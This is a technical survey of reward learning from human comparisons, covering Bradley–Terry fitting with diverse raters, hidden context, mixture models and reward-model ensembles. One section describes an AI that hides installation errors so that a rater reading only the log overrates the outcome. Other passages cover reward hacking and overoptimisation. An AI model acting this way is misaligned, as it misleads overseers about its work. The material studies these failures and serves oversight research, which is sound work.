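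A weaker kind of sameness preserves only behaviour. Two processes can share just their combined reward function, which scores each history using the average reward function the process assigns to that history. As the forum bot example showed, this function doesn't show whether the process was riggable. For the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the combined function gives 10 for hearing "banker" and 1 for hearing "doctor". Suppose a second child is always certain that this function is its objective. Its process is trivially uninfluenceable because it never learns anything about its objective, yet it asks the mother, just like the first child.

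| What two processes share after every complete history | Same best policies | Both riggable or neither | Both uninfluenceable or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of each candidate | yes | yes | yes |
| The average reward function | yes | yes | not always |
| The score of that history | yes | not always | not always |

The table assumes that the agents have the same prior over environments.

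## What human comparisons reveal when people and contexts differ

The corrections in the last section assume that the designers already have candidate reward functions and their probabilities. Developers of chat models have to estimate both from people's choices between pairs of answers, and those people don't all want the same thing. If 70% of raters have one reward function and 30% have another, an obvious target is the average of the two, weighted by those shares. Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, and in general that doesn't recover the weighted average.

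### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer X to answer Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(X preferred to Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The curve is steep near zero and almost flat beyond a gap of 5, and this flatness causes most of the problems described below.

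Training finds the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising a loss, the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. If X beats Y 73 times out of 100, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. If X wins all 100 comparisons, the fitted gap grows without limit, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, so developers need a prior or a penalty on large scores.

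A single set of scores can't reproduce every pattern of choices, because the formula makes odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 2 to 1 for X over Y and 3 to 1 for Y over Z, they must be 6 to 1 for X over Z. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that when the data break this rule, the fit finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions (KL divergence). The fit weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the result can depend on which pairs the developers asked about.

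### Raters who want different things

Suppose 70% of raters favour X by 1 point and the other 30% favour Y by 5.

| Raters | Gap in favour of X | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 73.1% |
| 30% | −5 | 0.7% |
| Average | −0.8 | 51.4% |

Y's average reward is 0.8 higher than X's, but X wins 51.4% of the comparisons. A single model that fits this figure gives X a lead of log(0.514/0.486), about 0.055, so an agent trained on it produces X.

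The model doesn't recover the average because averaging the raters' logistic curves is not the same as applying the logistic curve to their average. X wins 51.4% of the comparisons, but σ(−0.8) is only 31%. The two would always agree only if σ were a straight line. Because σ flattens out, a rater who already chooses Y 99.3% of the time can barely show a stronger preference by choosing Y more often. If the minority favoured Y by 50 points instead of 5, the average would favour Y by 14.3, but X would still win 51.2% of the comparisons.

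In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) approximate the error with the second derivative of σ:

average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gaps

Here the variance is 7.56 and the correction adds 31 percentage points, which gives 62%. That overshoots because the gaps are too far apart for one correction term, but the direction is right, since disagreement pulls the vote towards 50%.

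The formula also suggests that the problem mostly goes away when both gaps are small. If both are divided by ten, the majority favours X by 0.1 and the minority favours Y by 0.5. X then wins 48.1% of the comparisons, and the fitted model favours Y by 0.077, close to the true average of 0.08. Fitting one model is therefore a reasonable way to estimate the average when nobody feels strongly, but a poor one when a minority has strong preferences.

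More data of the same kind doesn't help. A population in which everybody favours X by 0.055 would also choose X 51.4% of the time. Without a record of who made each choice, the two populations produce identical data, but X has the higher average reward in only one of them. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, whatever continuous curve relates reward gaps to choices.

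### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are a rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, the day of the week, and random lapses of judgement. In their main illustration, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need them.

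They prove that the fitted scores rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, the model can represent any scores, and every pair is compared equally often. With only two answers, the Borda count is the share of votes, as in the 70/30 example.

Like the average reward, the Borda count can be written as an average over people, but each person's score for an answer is first replaced by its percentile among all their scores. This puts people on a common scale, although developers who fit a single model don't usually think of themselves as choosing a scale. It also gives less weight to extreme scores, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out may be welcome, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

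Like the normalisation rules discussed earlier, the Borda count depends on which options are on the list. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater and three answers:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The first answer beats the third in 57.5% of comparisons, and the second beats the third in 52.0%. If one set of scores explained both figures, the first answer would beat the second 55.5% of the time, but it wins only 49.8%. No single set of scores can match all three figures, so the fitted scores depend on how often each pair is compared. If the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives that raters see, the second answer gets the highest score, but at 4%, the first does. The second answer has the highest average reward in both cases.

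Shirali and colleagues then estimated each political group's rewards from its answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner. Because the rewards come from a model of how people choose, these counts measure how fragile the ranking is under that model, not how often deployed reward models have gone wrong.

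Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit does rank answers by their average reward if hidden context only adds random noise to each answer's reward, independently and with the same distribution. Training on numerical scores with squared error also recovers the average.

### Reward models that predict a distribution

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance. The other, which they call categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

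They tested both on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which raters judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The models' training data did not show which instruction a rater had followed. Using jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

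| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

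The cautious versions score each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. Without this rule, the distributional models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks, so the improvement came from the rule and not from a better estimate of the average. The distributions did show the effect of the mixed instructions. In the mean-and-variance model, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and only 53% for the two combined.

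A cautious rule needs more than the average reward function. Scrubbing the kitchen has an average of 5 under both the even-split mixture and the certain one, but its bottom 1% point is 0 under the first and 5 under the second. The rule therefore needs an accurate estimate of the spread, which comparisons alone can't provide. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. It proposes collecting labels that show how likely an answer is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the answer exceeds them with probability 84% and 16%, a normal distribution must have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

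These models still treat the scores of two answers as independent draws, but raters who love one answer may tend to hate the other. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that when scores follow a joint normal distribution, pairwise comparisons can't reveal such correlations, but asking people for the best of three answers can. Suppose answers A, B and C are equally good on average. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. But C wins about half of the three-way contests if A and B are near-duplicates that people like or dislike together, and a third of them if all three scores are independent.

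### Learning the mixture from comparisons

If developers can't recover the average reward function directly, they might try to recover the separate reward functions and average them. This is sometimes possible with anonymous comparisons. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that pairwise choice rates among at least five answers determine two Bradley–Terry reward functions and the share of raters who hold each. Counting equations makes this plausible. Five answers give ten pairs, and so ten equations, for nine unknowns (four reward differences for each function and one share), while four answers give six equations for seven unknowns. The result is generic, meaning that exceptions exist but a random choice of rewards would almost never produce one.

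In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. They use a result that k types can't always be identified from full rankings of m answers when m is 2k − 1 or less, so two types need rankings of at least four. There is no contradiction, since this result counts even one exception as a failure and doesn't give the raters extra answers to compare. It's also closer to the situation with chat models, where each prompt has its own answers and often only two of them. Their example shows what short rankings miss:

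- In one population, half of the raters rank four answers A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C.
- In another population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D.

Both populations give the same rankings of any two or three of the answers. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. In a test with artificial data, sorting raters into three or four types from pairwise comparisons was no better than guessing, but longer rankings fixed this.

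Because long rankings are expensive to collect, Li and colleagues generate extra answers with a base model not trained on preferences and put them at the bottom of each ranking. Averaged over two data sets, this improved the sorting of raters into types by 43.7% and the prediction of rankings by 15.2%, compared with a single ranking model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. However, no rater ranked the extra answers. The researchers checked their placement with reward models, which scored about 81% of the extra answers below the existing ones. The method therefore identifies types partly through an assumption that, by this check, is wrong for roughly one extra answer in five.

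Knowing which choices came from the same person gives more reliable information. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers a 50–50 vote between X and Y. Everyone might be choosing at random, half the raters might always choose X and half always Y, or everyone might be indifferent and have picked one because the form required it. Anonymous votes can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement, and letting people abstain reveals indifference.

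In the 70/30 example, two different raters disagree 50% of the time, while a single rater asked twice gives different answers only 28% of the time. If everyone favoured X by 0.055, both figures would be 50%. Asking each person twice therefore distinguishes the two populations, which anonymous votes couldn't do. Two answers per person still don't determine the average, because they give only two equations for three unknowns (the split between the two types and each type's choice rate). A third answer gives the last equation, provided people answer afresh each time rather than repeat an answer they remember.

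Strong preferences are still hard to measure. A gap of 5 means choosing Y 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 7 means 99.9%. Raising the gap from 5 to 7 changes about six answers in a thousand, but it moves the average from −0.8 to −1.4.

Shirali and colleagues avoid estimating each type separately by putting one rater of every type on a panel and keeping only the unanimous votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for X rather than Y are e raised to the sum of the raters' gaps. For a panel of seven majority raters and three minority raters, the sum is 7 − 15 = −8, and dividing by ten gives the correct average of −0.8. But such a panel votes unanimously for Y only about once in 10,000 times, and for X about once in 30 million.

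They tested a version with three types of simulated rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length answers. A reward model trained only on unanimous votes agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. They also prove that with more than three types, any method that trains a language model directly on the votes, without a reward model in between, can reach the right policy in the limit only if it discards the votes with disagreement. Training a reward model for each type and then averaging them avoids discarding those votes.

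*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also records who made each comparison. It fits a few shared reward functions and gives each rater their own convex combination of them. These functions can again be recombined, so we can't always identify the true ones from the comparisons. For example, a rater who is 80% R1 and 20% R2 is equally well described as 65% (1.5R1 − 0.5R2) and 35% (1.5R2 − 0.5R1). Each rater's own reward function and the average over raters are the same either way.

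Some developers may only want to preserve the disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward functions such that, for any pair of answers, the fraction of functions that prefer one answer matches the fraction of people who prefer it. A set whose size is proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average error of ε. The set preserves the size of a minority but not how strongly its members feel. In the 70/30 case, 51.4% of the functions would prefer X.

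### When one rater can't see everything

Comparisons can also be hard to learn from because raters see only part of what happened. Skalse and colleagues catalogue what comparisons leave undetermined, but they assume that raters see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption for a single rater with a fixed reward function.

In one example, an AI installs software on a user's computer and the rater sees only the log. The AI can run the installation normally or add a command that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same log either way, so the rater's choices depend on the reward they expect given what they believe happened.

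Suppose a rater sees a log that reports success and thinks normal success and success with errors hidden are equally likely. If the rater values this log at 10 points more than doing nothing, we can infer only that the rewards for the two outcomes average 10, relative to doing nothing. They could be 10 and 10, 13 and 7, or 0 and 20.

Lang and colleagues put the rater's beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each thing the rater might see and a column for each thing that might have happened. If G is the true reward function, the functions that fit the rater's choices are exactly

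G + N + constant, for every N with B × N = 0

where N must also be a change that some step-by-step reward scheme could produce. In the example, N adds any amount to the reward for hiding errors and subtracts the same amount from the reward for normal success. The fitting functions form an affine set, so every affine combination of them also fits. From (13, 7) and (7, 13) we can make 1.5 × (13, 7) − 0.5 × (7, 13) = (16, 4), and we can go on stretching without limit. No amount of this feedback bounds how much might be at stake.

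If an agent has to act on an average reward function, that average therefore depends partly on the agent's prior. Every function in the set makes the rater's choices equally probable, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the functions' relative probabilities. Suppose the designers start with independent normal distributions for two rewards, centred on 8 for normal success and 0 for success with hidden errors. The feedback implies that the two rewards add up to 20, so their means must rise by 12 in total, each in proportion to its variance.

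| Prior variance (normal : hidden errors) | Average reward for normal success | Average reward with errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 14 | 6 |
| 1 : 3 | 11 | 9 |
| 1 : 9 | 9.2 | 10.8 |

In the last row, the agent prefers to hide errors even though the prior mean was firmly against it. The designers were very unsure about that reward, more so than about any other, and the feedback shifted it. A penalty on large scores is also a prior, centred on 0, and it would score both kinds of success equally. I expect few developers think of the penalty as a statement about hidden errors.

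Ordinary training does worse because it ignores the rater's beliefs and treats a log that looks good as a good outcome. Lang and colleagues prove that when ordinary training produces a suboptimal policy, and the optimal policy doesn't look best to the rater, the learned policy either makes the rater overestimate its results more often or gives up reward to prevent underestimation. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training with a correct model of the rater's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, it found the best policy by luck, because the feedback left the reward ambiguous.

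Requiring rewards to arrive step by step can greatly reduce the ambiguity. In another example, where the AI may print long logs that the rater dislikes, it removes the ambiguity completely. If the designer instead allows any score for any complete history, every N with B × N = 0 remains possible.

### Modelling what raters believe

People don't form probabilities for every possible history, and couldn't write them all down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with features, the higher-level properties that a person cares about. The reward for a history is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the person values that feature. A rater's belief about what happened is then a list of feature strengths.

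Suppose the feature "installed" is worth a points and "errors hidden" is worth h points. Raters give 10 points to a log that suggests a successful installation with even odds that errors were hidden, so a + 0.5h = 10. More logs with the same ratio of the two features can't determine a and h separately. But if some logs plainly show the command that hides errors, and raters give a successful installation with that command 7 points, then a + h = 7, so h = −6 and a = 13. The designers can then score any history whose features they can measure, even one that raters couldn't judge themselves.

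Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity about the reward. This holds if the raters' beliefs, taken together, span every combination of features that can occur. Designers should therefore vary what raters see, because one log that resolves an ambiguity is more useful than many that leave it unresolved.

This still requires knowing the raters' features and beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it is complete and can represent every reward function and every pattern of feedback that the exact model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the concepts people use. The suggestion is preliminary and they haven't tested it. It would fail if the AI model lacked a concept that matters to raters.

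### One average or the whole mixture

Shirali and colleagues make a technical case for the average. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, so the result of combining them shouldn't depend on those constants. They prove that, under mild conditions, only affine combinations meet this requirement. Suppose the robot tries to help whichever of Ann and Bob is worse off. It makes the simple dinner, which gives both of them 6. Adding 20 to all Ann's scores is consistent with any choice she could make, but it leaves Bob always worse off, so the robot cooks the elaborate dinner instead. The same change doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks the dinners.

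But a similar test for scale would rule out the plain average too, and the Bradley–Terry model seems to avoid this only because it assumes that everyone is equally noisy. If two raters care equally about an answer but one clicks carelessly, the model infers smaller reward differences for the careless rater, and the average gives that person less weight. So I think the argument works better against the alternatives than for equal weights.

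How much the mixture is worth depends on whether the system can find out whom it is serving. In the 70/30 case, let the majority score X at 1 and Y at 0, and the minority X at 0 and Y at 5:

| What the system does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone X, as the single fitted model recommends | 0.7 |
| Gives everyone Y, as the average reward recommends | 1.5 |
| Finds out each person's type and gives them what they prefer | 2.2 |

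Learning which of the two reward functions a person has improves on the best single answer by 0.7 points. As with the household robot, only a system that has kept the two functions separate can get this improvement, and a chat assistant usually learns something about the person it is talking to. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may still be better where shared standards of truth or safety matter more than individual taste.

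Some decisions, such as how to allocate donated kidneys, affect everyone at once, so there is no single individual to ask about. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that Harsanyi's theorem supports using the average or another weighted sum in these cases. But people who know that their stated intensities count have a reason to exaggerate them. Picking a person at random and doing what that person prefers gives nobody a reason to lie, and its average value in the 70/30 case is 0.94. Holding a separate yes-or-no vote on each decision also removes the incentive to exaggerate, but only because it ignores intensity, and X wins by 70 to 30.

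## Combining several reward models: averages, minimums and uncertainty penalties

Developers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons. Training a chat model requires a single score for each answer, so developers must choose a rule for combining the models' scores. The linearity result supports using the plain mean. Several research groups have proposed more cautious rules that lower an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it, because a high score from one model may be a mistake that the chat model has learned to exploit. These rules can give an answer different scores under two ensembles with the same average, so the representation matters even for a system that will learn nothing more.

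### Four ways to turn several scores into one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- the mean of the models' scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest score that any model gives
- the variance penalty, which is the mean minus λ times the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement counts.

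A fourth rule comes from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*:

score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r runs over the models' scores and β is a positive number. The rule comes from imagining an adversary who changes the models' probabilities to make the expected score as low as possible. To limit these changes, β times the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities is added to the quantity the adversary minimizes.

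Suppose two equally probable models score an answer 8 and 5, and β is 1. The adversary minimizes the total by multiplying each model's probability by e^(−r), where r is its score, and rescaling. This puts 95% on the model that gives 5. The expected score falls from 6.5 to 5.14, the penalty for changing the probabilities is 0.50, and the total is 5.64. If β is 10, the penalty for the same change is ten times as large, so the adversary raises that model's probability only to 57%, and the total is 6.39.

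The mean and the worst case are the two extremes of this rule. As β grows, no change is worth its price and the score approaches the mean, 6.5. As β shrinks towards 0, changes become free and the score approaches the minimum, 5. For values in between, Hahami and colleagues expand the formula in powers of 1/β:

score = mean − variance/(2β) + smaller terms that depend on the shape of the distribution

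The first two terms are the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). When the scores follow a normal distribution, the remaining terms are zero and the variance penalty is exact. Otherwise it is an approximation, and a bad one when β is small. In the example, with scores of 8 and 5, the variance penalty at β = 0.5 gives 6.5 − 2.25 = 4.25, while the exact rule gives 5.35. The value 4.25 is lower than either model's score, so no adversary could reach it by reweighting the two.

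Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because with five models the estimated variance already has a typical error of about 71%, and the estimates of the later terms are worse. They also suggest a value for λ, which developers usually choose by trial and error. Training normally penalizes the model for drifting away from the original chat model, and for simplicity they use that penalty's coefficient as β, though they say the two numbers play different roles and need not be equal.

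### A fourth option for the robot

Suppose the household robot can also clean the kitchen properly and heat up some soup (D), which scores 8 under R1 and 5 under R2. D's average is 6.5, compared with 6 for the simple dinner. The next table shows D's score under each rule, using the candidates in Armstrong's four mixtures as reward models. The simple dinner scores 6 under every rule and every mixture, so the robot chooses D wherever the entry is above 6.

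| Mixture | D's scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 0.3 | Exponential, β = 10 | Exponential, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 8, 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 5.83 | 6.39 | 5.64 |
| Three-way | 8, 5, 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 6.16 | 6.44 | 5.98 |
| Certain | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Stretched | 9.5, 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.80 | 6.06 | 4.19 |

A robot that uses the worst case makes the simple dinner if its designers wrote down R1 and R2, and chooses D if they wrote down only the average. The variance penalty separates the mixtures differently because, unlike the worst case, it takes account of probabilities. Even if the designers put 99.9% on the average and 0.05% on each of R1 and R2, the worst case would still be 5. Under the exponential rule with the even split, the robot switches from the simple dinner to D when β passes about 2.1.

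All four rules return r when every model gives an answer the same score r. Among rules with this property, only the mean doesn't depend on the representation. If we replace a mixture with its average reward function, each answer has only one score, its average under the mixture, so the rule returns that average. A rule that doesn't depend on the representation must return the same number for the original mixture, so it is the mean.

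Rescaling the candidates can also affect a cautious robot's choice. Under the rescaled candidates from earlier, 0.625R1 and 2.5R2, D scores 5 and 12.5, and the simple dinner scores 3.75 and 15. The worst case is now 5 for D and 3.75 for the simple dinner, so a cautious robot with this mixture chooses D.

All of these rules score one answer at a time, so the result is an ordinary reward function and training can proceed as usual. Taking the ensemble's minimum therefore differs from judging a whole policy by the candidate reward function that gives it the lowest expected reward. Under that rule, tossing a coin between scrubbing and the elaborate dinner was worth 5, since the toss has an expected reward of 5 under each candidate. The ensemble's minimum is 0 for both outcomes, so the toss is worth 0.

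### An offset for every prompt

Cautious rules have a second problem when the reward models are trained on comparisons, because comparisons don't determine the constant offset in each model's scores. Adding 20 to all of Ann's scores changed the robot's choice when it tried to help whichever of Ann and Bob was worse off. Taking the lowest score across models has the same weakness, because changing one model's offset can change which response wins. The offsets can also differ from one prompt to the next.

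Suppose model 1 scores answers X and Y as 1 and 0, and model 2 scores them as 0 and 2. The table shows the combined scores for X and Y, in that order, after we add a constant to both of model 2's scores.

| Added to model 2 | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | Exponential, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4.5, −4: Y | −10, −8: Y | −19.6, −12: Y | −9.31, −7.31: Y |
| 0 | 0.5, 1: Y | 0, 0: tie | 0.38, 0.5: Y | 0.38, 0.57: Y |
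| +10 | 5.5, 6: Y | 1, 0: X | −4.6, −12: X | 1.69, 0.69: X |

The mean always favours Y by half a point. With a large offset, the worst case is just the score from whichever model scores lower overall. The variance penalty fails for a related reason, because most of the variance it measures comes from the gap between the two offsets. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) make the more general point that two judges can rank every answer identically and still appear to disagree strongly.

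In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) call the minimum and the median meaningless when each model has its own offset. They therefore add a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each comparison to add up to 0. In the example, model 1 then scores X at 0.5 and Y at −0.5, and model 2 scores X at −1 and Y at 1. The minimum is −1 for X and −0.5 for Y, so Y wins.

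This removes the ambiguity by convention, and other conventions are possible. Suppose the developers treat X as a reference answer and set its score to 0 in both models. Model 1 then gives Y −1 and model 2 gives it 2, so the worst case is 0 for X and −1 for Y, and X wins. This convention has a clear meaning, which is to leave the reference answer only if every model prefers the alternative. The comparisons fit both conventions equally well, so the developers have to choose one for some other reason. (They also have to put the models on a common scale, as they would for any weighted sum.)

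Removing the offsets can also make results worse. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied selecting training data with a reward model by keeping the best-scoring 30% of answers from hundreds of prompts at once. They subtracted from each score the average score of some reference answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but human ratings of the selected answers' helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across six reward models, on a scale from 0 to 4.

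Three of those models had learned from comparisons, which don't determine the offset, and they lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their offsets evidently carried some information about quality anyway. Numerical ratings can give the offset a definite meaning. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a model on four rated answers per prompt, with and without the prompt's average rating as a target. Including it made the selected answers about 0.12 points more helpful, but the model ranked answers to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% of pairs right, against 76.1%).

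### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues tested the first three rules in a simulation, where they could measure the true reward. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They used these labels to train five much smaller reward models, identical except for their random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to roughly match how often human raters disagree.

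They optimised against the ensemble using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the highest-scoring one is kept. They used values of n up to 12,500. With both methods they looked for overoptimisation, where the ensemble's score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

In best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final true reward over a single small model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped labels. Taking the worst case or penalising variance produced no overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the worst case and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for drifting from the original model eliminated the rest without reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient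 of 0.2, which reduced its performance.

They also tracked how much the five models disagreed about the answers during reinforcement learning on noisy labels. The variance in the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when training on the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. This is good evidence that training on the mean moved the language model towards answers that some of the five models overrated.

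Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead of simulated ones and reached a less encouraging conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and then trained five reward models from each, using different seeds again. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles built from different ones. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model.

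The table shows the share of prompts on which the answer chosen by best-of-n sampling beat an answer from the original model. Each ensemble has five members with different pretraining. The small reward models have 220 million parameters and the large ones 3 billion. Best-of-n sampling used 64 answers per prompt in the summarisation tests and 32 in the assistant test.

| Rule | Summaries, small reward models | Summaries, large reward models | Assistant, large reward models |
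|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Worst case | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat the single model, and the choice of rule mattered less than having an ensemble. The mean did best with large reward models, but the cautious rules were slightly ahead of it with small ones. Ensembles that shared a pretrained model did worse than those that didn't. On summaries with large reward models, for example, their mean won on 87.3% of prompts, compared with 90.0% for the others.

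All the rules had limits under reinforcement learning. With the small reward models on summaries, the larger judge's average score for a single model peaked at −0.40 and fell to −1.78 when Eisenstein and colleagues loosened the drift penalty. The score for the mean of five models peaked at −0.34 and fell to −0.82. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the peak to −0.25, but the score then fell slightly lower, to −0.96.

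An ensemble of five separately pretrained models takes a lot of compute, so later work looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs, including reward models that share all but their last layer, and a method that averages the parameters of several models into one. Averaging parameters reduces the compute needed for scoring, but it leaves developers with only one score per answer, so they can't penalise disagreement between models. In effect, they go from being evenly split between several reward functions to being certain of one mixture of them.

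### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues found that some flaws persisted with every ensemble they tried. In the human preference data for the assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, except when the goal was factual accuracy, where they became short and left out numbers. The individual reward models shared the same weaknesses, so disagreement between them could not have revealed these flaws.

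Afrin and Shihab show why no rule can use the scores alone to correct a bias that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all score answers in list form 3 points too high. Five accurate judges would give the same scores if lists really were 3 points better. The mean, the worst case, the variance penalty and the exponential rule use only those scores, so none can distinguish the two situations. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as an exact check of whether the answer is right.

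Judges can also share part of their error. If J judges have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, the mean's error has a variance of

variance of one judge × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging four independent judges would cut the variance to a quarter of a single judge's. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.625, as it would with 1.6 independent judges. In tests on real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent judges. They also prove that, apart from any offset, the mean overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, where v measures the spread of the mean's error and K is the number of answers searched. This bound grows slowly but without limit as K increases.

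Their comparison of aggregation rules used school-level mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an ensemble of five judges chose one. On the 120 test problems, averaging the judges' scores chose a right answer 12 times. Using the worst-case score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting judges by how their errors correlate each did so 13 times. The best single judge did so 9 times. A perfect chooser would have got 44, so every rule missed most of the available right answers. The cautious rules beat the mean by only one problem in 120, which could easily be chance.

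### Several judges, several answers

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) treat uncertainty about the reward as a reason to produce varied answers rather than cautious ones. Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), samples several answers to the same prompt, takes the highest score among them under each reward function, and averages these highest scores over the functions.

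Suppose the household robot draws two proposals independently, each equally likely to be scrubbing or the elaborate dinner. Three times in four, at least one proposal is scrubbing, so the expected reward under R1 is 7.5. It is also 7.5 under R2, so the average is 7.5, compared with 6.5 for a robot that always proposes D. If the designers instead write down only the average reward function, scrubbing and the elaborate dinner are worth 5 each, and D is again the best choice. ROSA therefore depends on the representation as much as the cautious rules do, but this is by design, because the variety of the answers is supposed to reflect the variety of the candidate reward functions.

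GX-Chen and colleagues work out the best policy when each reward function accepts exactly one answer and no two accept the same one. If the functions are equally probable, the policy gives each accepted answer equally often whenever it samples two or more answers. Otherwise, how often it should give each answer depends on the number of samples. With two functions at 70% and 30%, the policy should give their answers with probabilities of 70% and 30% if it samples twice, and 57% and 43% if it samples four times.

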